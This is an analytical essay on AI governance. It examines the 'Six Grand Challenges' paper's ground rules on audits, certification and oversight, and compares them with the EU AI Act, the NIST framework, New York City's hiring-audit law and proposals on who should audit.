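A bigger problem is that the development team, which is best placed to foresee a harm, sits at the personal end of the continuum, while sanctions sit at the opposite end. Nothing at the personal end stops the team from releasing the product anyway. Training would help a team that had overlooked a danger, but it would do little to stop a manager who knew of the danger and had a deadline to meet.

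Legislators may take years to pass a law, but once it is in force, it can require checks before anyone sells a product, as building codes do. The draft AI Act that "Six Grand Challenges" discusses would have regulated how companies design and train high-risk systems. The paper's argument supports early action by developers, but it is a weak reason to expect that such action will reduce the need for law.

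### The five ground rules

To turn the principles into practice, the authors give a checklist of five ground rules for any governance framework.

Environmental well-being comes first. Developers should use less data and energy, and openly report carbon emissions during design, development and deployment, including "Scope 3" emissions, the indirect ones from suppliers and customers. An independent body should check these reports, and users should be able to see their own emissions. This rule is the easiest to audit because emissions can be measured in a standard unit. But "Six Grand Challenges" warns of rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more. If each query takes half the energy and people make three times as many, total consumption rises by 50%. An auditor would therefore need figures for both total consumption and consumption per query.

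The second rule is independent certification of AI products and services, so that buyers know what they are getting. The paper cites prototype privacy and security labels modelled on nutrition labels, and a quality mark for responsible robotics then being piloted. It calls for governments to mandate certification at scale. Food labels work because laboratories can measure sugar and salt, but AI has few equally settled quantities. The paper acknowledges part of this problem when it says labels will be useful only with explainable systems, standardised ways of interpreting them, and enforcement.

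The third rule, independent oversight, supports the first two because someone outside the company has to check the carbon accounts and the certificates. The authors write that no company should be allowed to "mark its own homework" and that any claim to be trustworthy or to meet ethical standards must be verifiable. They reject self-regulation as insufficient because it relies on a moral duty rather than a legal one.

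"Six Grand Challenges" also treats algorithms as socio-technical systems, whose meaning and effects depend on the people and cultures that use them. An audit limited to the software would therefore miss some failures. For example, a hospital's warning system may pass every test of its code and still fail patients because nurses have learned to ignore its constant alarms.

A claim is verifiable only if some finding could prove it false, so a company would have to replace "our system is trustworthy" with something like "our system misses fewer than 2% of tumours in every age group". The rule covers only the claims a company chooses to make, so a cautious company could comply by claiming very little. Mandatory certification would close this loophole if it specified what every company has to claim.

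"Six Grand Challenges" adopts Shneiderman's three forms of oversight: planning review, continuous monitoring and analysis of failures. It adds that auditors need standardised audit trails, along with better tools, methods and resources. The trails would contain detailed logs of everything done to satisfy guidelines on responsible AI. Engineers would use them to examine the design and make the system more robust. People could also use them in legal proceedings to challenge decisions made at any point in the system's life.

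These two uses can conflict. An engineer who writes "we are worried about the error rate for older patients" helps colleagues fix the problem, but also gives a claimant's lawyer useful evidence. If companies expect their logs to appear in court, they have a reason to record fewer doubts. Rules on what a company must log, and penalties for gaps, would reduce that incentive. The paper calls for standard logs but does not discuss this conflict.

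A record of steps taken to follow guidelines also differs from Shneiderman's flight recorder, which logs the machine's actions. Crash investigators could not learn when a car braked from a file showing that the company held its fairness review on time. The authors want the trail to cover a system's whole life, which could include a log of the machine's actions, but they do not specify one.

The fourth rule is to involve multiple stakeholders, on the principle that the people a product affects must have a part in developing it. According to "Six Grand Challenges", "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) designers and regulators can no longer assume authority over people who hold different values. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the paper's own authors, who are mostly Western. The paper also asks developers to seek and implement as many perspectives as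 possible, which cannot work literally because some perspectives conflict.

The documentation rule deals with this more realistically. Developers should record whom they consulted, what trade-offs they made and whose concerns they failed to accommodate. Suppose a city buys a system for allocating social housing, and a disability group objects that it ignores the need for ground-floor flats. The record would show whether the developer heard the objection and why the developer overruled it. The group could then contest the reason, although a well-documented decision may still be unjust. The authors acknowledge that this makes the files longer, and that reviewers must still be able to understand them.

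### What changed from Shneiderman's scheme

The ground rules keep much of Shneiderman's earlier work, including the audit trail, certification, the three kinds of outside review and the idea that governance needs several levels. The paper adds the environment, which had little place in his scheme for reliable, safe and trustworthy systems. It also adds non-Western stakeholders and a record of the trade-offs and the objections that developers rejected. These additions extend governance beyond whether a system works safely to whether it should exist in its present form and who had a say.

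The governance chapter drops insurers and near-miss reporting from the scheme. Xu still included both when summarising the scheme in 2026, so the field had not abandoned them. Without insurers' financial interest in audits, the paper's proposals rely more on governments and on companies' goodwill.

The loss of near-miss reporting is stranger because such reporting is a good example of the prospective governance that "Six Grand Challenges" calls for. Co-author Sean McGregor came from the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database. The database had documented more than 1,000 AI-related accidents by the time of Xu's overview. But a public database mostly records events that outsiders noticed, and a near miss is usually known only within the company unless someone there has to report it.

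### Who audits, with what access, and what happens next

The governance chapter raises the question of who carries out oversight and checks for accountability, but only rules out the company itself. It does not specify whether a regulator, an insurer or the developer would appoint the auditor, or who would pay.

"Six Grand Challenges" recognizes the danger when it discusses government expert groups. It asks who appoints the members and to whom they answer, and argues that disclosing ties to companies is not enough. It does not ask the same questions about auditors, although its co-authors Falco, Shneiderman and Jirotka had already helped write a proposal that offered a partial remedy by licensing auditors and punishing false reports.

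The paper is nearly as vague about auditors' access. Audit trails would give an auditor documents, and the explainability principle implies that outsiders should be able to reconstruct a decision. But the paper proposes no right to examine the training data, run tests on the model or interview staff. An auditor who can read only the company's records has to rely on the company's own account of its system.

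"Six Grand Challenges" calls for enforcement and for holding rule-breakers accountable, but it does not say what should happen after a failed audit. It specifies no sanction, deadline or right of appeal. Suppose an auditor finds that a certified triage system underrates the pain of one group of patients. Someone would have to decide whether the hospital must switch it off that day, whether the maker has six months to repair it, and whether earlier patients are told.

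A research agenda need not settle all this, and "Six Grand Challenges" leaves some of it to other researchers. Its table of research directions includes the questions of what the best model is for certifying responsible design according to FIRE, and how the documentation of independent oversight can be both explainable and comprehensible. Leaving the model open is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's demand for mandatory certification at scale. A government that followed the paper in 2023 would have had to require a certificate before anyone knew what it should certify. The table includes no questions about auditors' pay, appointment or powers.

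A more serious gap is that none of the five governance entries in the table of recommendations includes an independent audit. The entries cover frameworks that promote well-being, existing well-being metrics, transparency across the whole system, the integration of governance into development, and clear guidelines on interpretability for certification. The conclusion mentions independent oversight, especially for widely used AI, so the authors had not abandoned the idea.

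The omission matters because this table sets out tasks for researchers, developers, business leaders and policymakers. It has no column for auditors, insurers or civil society groups. A minister could complete every item on governance without creating a body able to contradict a company.

### Xu's restatement in 2026

In his 2026 overview of human-centered AI, co-author Wei Xu calls the fifth challenge "governance and oversight", a short form that the 2023 paper also uses in places. He describes it as a call for regulatory frameworks that protect human and ecological well-being, and says governance relies on frameworks at several levels and on existing welfare indicators. His summary includes the aim and the continuum but omits the ban on companies assessing their own work. It lists auditability under responsible AI as a property of the system, which does not mean that anyone actually audits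 it.

Xu elsewhere calls for enforceable policies and liability rules that make people answerable for harm, and he makes sustainability one of nine guiding principles. He also presents a five-level maturity model, developed with Stu Winby, for companies that want to become more human-centered. At the second level, a company adopts basic guidelines in response to external pressure. By the fourth, it measures itself through fairness audits and incident reports, and at the fifth, the human-centered approach is part of its culture.

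The maturity model brings back incident reporting, which the 2023 ground rules left out, but as something a company does for itself. Shneiderman relied on outside pressure to ensure that a company's safety culture was genuine, whereas in the maturity model that pressure mainly gets a company started. Xu names outside auditors, insurers and regulators when he summarises Shneiderman's scheme, but not when he summarises the challenge he wrote with Shneiderman.

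## The EU AI Act, the NIST framework and audit mandates since 2023

When Ozmen Garibay and colleagues discussed the EU's AI Act, it was still a draft that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The draft sorted AI by use, banning uses that posed an "unacceptable risk" and setting rules for systems in high-risk fields. They described facial recognition in public places as a use that could never be acceptable. That overstated the ban, which covered only real-time identification for law enforcement and had exceptions, as it does in the adopted Act.

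Ozmen Garibay and her colleagues worried most about how the draft EU AI Act defined AI. The draft covered software built with any listed technique, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. They cited a complaint from the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, that this would regulate a broad array of software and raise developers' costs. They also feared that too narrow a definition would alienate the United States because of its emphasis on innovation. This reasoning is hard to follow, since a narrow definition would leave more American products unregulated.

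The final Act drops the list of techniques. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The definition therefore excludes programs that only execute rules their programmers wrote.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed the most important ones through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

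| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the duties already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content |
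| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the 2023 paper because most of the Act's provisions that correspond to the paper's ground rules apply only to high-risk systems. As of December 2026, providers of hiring tools do not yet have to keep the logs the Act requires or pass its conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the requirements. These obligations were originally due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026 but were delayed by 16 months.

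The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives as its reasons late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and assess AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

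The amendment also weakened a duty related to the paper's call for public education about AI. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

### The ground rules in the adopted Act

Similarities between the Commission's draft and the 2023 paper show which of the paper's ideas legislators were willing to make binding. Because the draft predates the paper, they do not show that the paper had any influence.

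The EU AI Act makes audit trails mandatory for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, which is close to Shneiderman's flight recorder. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a rejected job applicant who doesn't suspect the software until a year later.

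Article 11 and Annex IV require a provider to document a system's development before selling it. The file must describe the design choices, the assumptions behind them, the data, the tests and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the technical requirements. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years. Annex IV does not require the record of consultations and rejected objections that the paper recommends. The file is for regulators, so a group whose objection the developer overruled has no right to read it.

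The EU AI Act gives affected people little say in how AI systems are developed. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that use credit scoring, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Article 95 encourages consultation during design, but only through voluntary codes of conduct.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These duties match several of the conditions that researchers have proposed for effective oversight, but neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case, so an employer could give a well-trained overseer only 15 seconds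 per applicant.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. According to Osborne Clarke's text, an incident counts only if it leads to actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law. This excludes near misses, a gap also found in the 2023 paper.

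"Six Grand Challenges" expressed the hope that the Act would require environmental well-being, but it mostly does not. Article 1 includes environmental protection among the Act's aims, but the specific duties are limited. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to regulators on request. Article 40 calls for standards that would help reduce the energy use of high-risk systems, and Article 95 leaves wider environmental commitments to voluntary codes. The Act does not require anyone to publish the independently checked carbon accounts that the paper called for.

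### Who carries out the conformity assessment

For most high-risk uses in Annex III, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. The 2023 paper ruled out such self-assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the procedures, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* has since adjusted for products.

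| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | The provider, with no notified body |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
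| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

Under the biometrics rule, a provider can avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, which are the EU's officially recognised technical standards. While the relevant standards and specifications are missing, a notified body must do the assessment, so finishing the standards will reduce the amount of compulsory outside review.

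Even a notified body is not fully independent of the company it assesses, because the company may choose which body to use. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The European Parliament and Council also made the Commission responsible for assessing systems before sale if they need third-party assessment and its AI Office supervises them. These include systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company.

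A provider that passes its own assessment puts the CE mark on the system. For a hiring tool, the mark will be the provider's own declaration, though it looks like the independent certificate that the 2023 paper called for. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The first assessment therefore has to cover the system's later behaviour.

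The practical case for self-assessment is that Europe has few bodies able to assess AI, and making providers wait for one could keep useful products off the market without making them safer. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. But the Commission will struggle to judge self-assessment from providers' own files.

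Regulators can check a system after it goes on sale. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation and training data, and to source code if other checks have failed. The authorities can order a system withdrawn, and Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules. The Act is much more specific about access and sanctions than the 2023 paper, although most of its independent oversight comes after a product reaches the public.

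Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already imposes a stricter audit duty, requiring very large online platforms and search engines to undergo regular independent audits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* makes those audits and the platforms' risk assessments the starting point for examining AI built into such services.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the paper. NIST had circulated drafts during 2022, so the overlap is again not evidence that the paper influenced the framework. The framework is voluntary and has no penalties.

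NIST divides the work into four functions. A company that buys software to screen job applicants might apply them as follows:

- Govern: managers write policies, decide who answers for the screener and train the staff. This function supports the other three.
- Map: the team establishes what the screener is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: the team tests the screener for accuracy, bias, security and other risks, and keeps checking it in use.
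- Manage: managers rank the risks and decide what to do about them, which may mean switching the screener off.

A company can follow the NIST framework's advice on regular assessment without using outside assessors. Measure 1.3 recommends assessment by internal experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers "and/or independent assessors". It also recommends consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Because each organisation sets its own tolerance, a company that accepts more risk can justify consulting fewer people. Measure 2.12 recommends assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and running models, but does not recommend that anyone verify the result.

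The NIST framework covers more of the 2023 paper's agenda than the AI Act does, including the environment and affected communities, because following it is optional. It can still have legal effect. A 2025 Texas law protects some companies that find and fix a violation through an internal review if they substantially follow NIST's generative AI profile, a July 2024 supplement to the framework.

NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. In July 2025, in *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House recommended revising it sooner to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's environmental item does not mention climate change, so a narrow edit could leave it unchanged. The recommendation still departs from the 2023 paper, which put environmental well-being first and included diversity, equity and inclusion in its definition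 of fairness.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City provides the best evidence of what happens when a government requires outside AI audits. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

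The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. American employers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

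In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites and job postings of 391 employers, as an applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and transparency notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may have acted lawfully. Some may use no such software, and others may have decided that theirs does not "substantially assist" a decision. The law leaves that judgment largely to the employer, and an outsider cannot tell which employers broke the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

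Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because an employer with a poor result could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law does not cover it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American institute Data & Society interviewed more than a dozen auditors and other experts between June 2023 and January 2024. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. Auditors often struggled to get the data they needed and had no clear standards for their role. Early versions of the law put the audit duty on the companies that make the software, but lobbying shifted it to employers, who are less likely to understand the software or hold its data.

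The law did give auditors a standard test, and they told the researchers that some companies had adopted wider responsible AI practices because of it. One interviewee called it the "first pancake", a first attempt that usually goes badly but helps improve later ones. Groves recommends a public register of audits, rights to access data, power for regulators to inspect companies, and penalties too large to treat as a business cost. New York's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

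Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

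Relying on complaints to enforce this kind of law works poorly, because rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them, and the notice meant to tell them is often missing. The Comptroller's result also suggests that few violations were known partly because the city did little to look for them. New York mandated the independent audit that the 2023 paper recommended, but most employers could ignore the requirement at little risk because no regulator actively checked which of them had to comply.

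### The White House accord

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments for the most advanced AI. One set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

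The accord reaches companies that New York's law was not meant to cover, and six named firms are easier to monitor than thousands of employers. But the firms are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because they hire the people who will judge them, they also have the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter law later.

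### Who should audit

The 2023 paper did not settle who should appoint or pay auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) approached this question by comparing audits in nine fields, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software. They distinguished four types of auditor, each with typical strengths and weaknesses.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Resources |
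|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Strong, under public scrutiny | By legal mandate and security clearance | Slow to adjust |
| Private firm appointed by a public body | Wins repeat work through quality | Depends on clearance | Slowed by public tendering |
| Private firm chosen by the developer | May be lenient to win repeat work | Depends on clearance | Flexible |
| The developer's own staff | Weak, because of private interests | Full internal access | Available at once |

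The developer's own staff know the system best but have the most to lose by criticising it. Outsiders can criticise more freely but may see only what the company chooses to show them. Public bodies can avoid this trade-off if the law gives them a right of access, though they then need experts whom technology companies also want to hire.

In the nine fields, public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm was severe and uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify and where the information was sensitive. Aviation regulators help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under a public body's supervision.

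Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could review company governance, security and a model's visible behaviour. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this.

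Their study describes how industries divide the work and does not measure which arrangement catches more problems. Better evidence comes from an experiment they cite, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For a random group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of central payment, and pollution is easier to measure than a model's risks. Still, it gives good reason to worry about New York's employers, the accord's six companies and most EU providers that need a notified body, all of which choose their own assessors.

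### Who should write the audit standards

An independent auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed standards can do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model, image input and image generation within about a year of its release. Early in 2023, programs such as AutoGPT chained a language model's outputs to pursue multi-step plans, a use that the designers of earlier tests had not anticipated.

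Their alternative is a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods, as accounting boards do for financial reports. It would have auditors examine a company's data collection, training process and safety culture as well as the finished model, because tampering with training data may leave no visible trace in the model. Developers, regulators and the people AI affects would take part.

Manheim and colleagues are right that a test written for one generation of models may miss the dangers of the next. But their claim that fixed standards are harmful does not fit the later evidence well. A fixed test was one of the few parts of New York's law that worked, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because standards did not exist. A board that tried to satisfy every group could be as slow as Europe's standards organisations, and companies would struggle to prepare for rules that kept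 changing. The board would probably do better to publish a basic test early and revise it on a fixed schedule, so that auditors could start work before the experts agreed.
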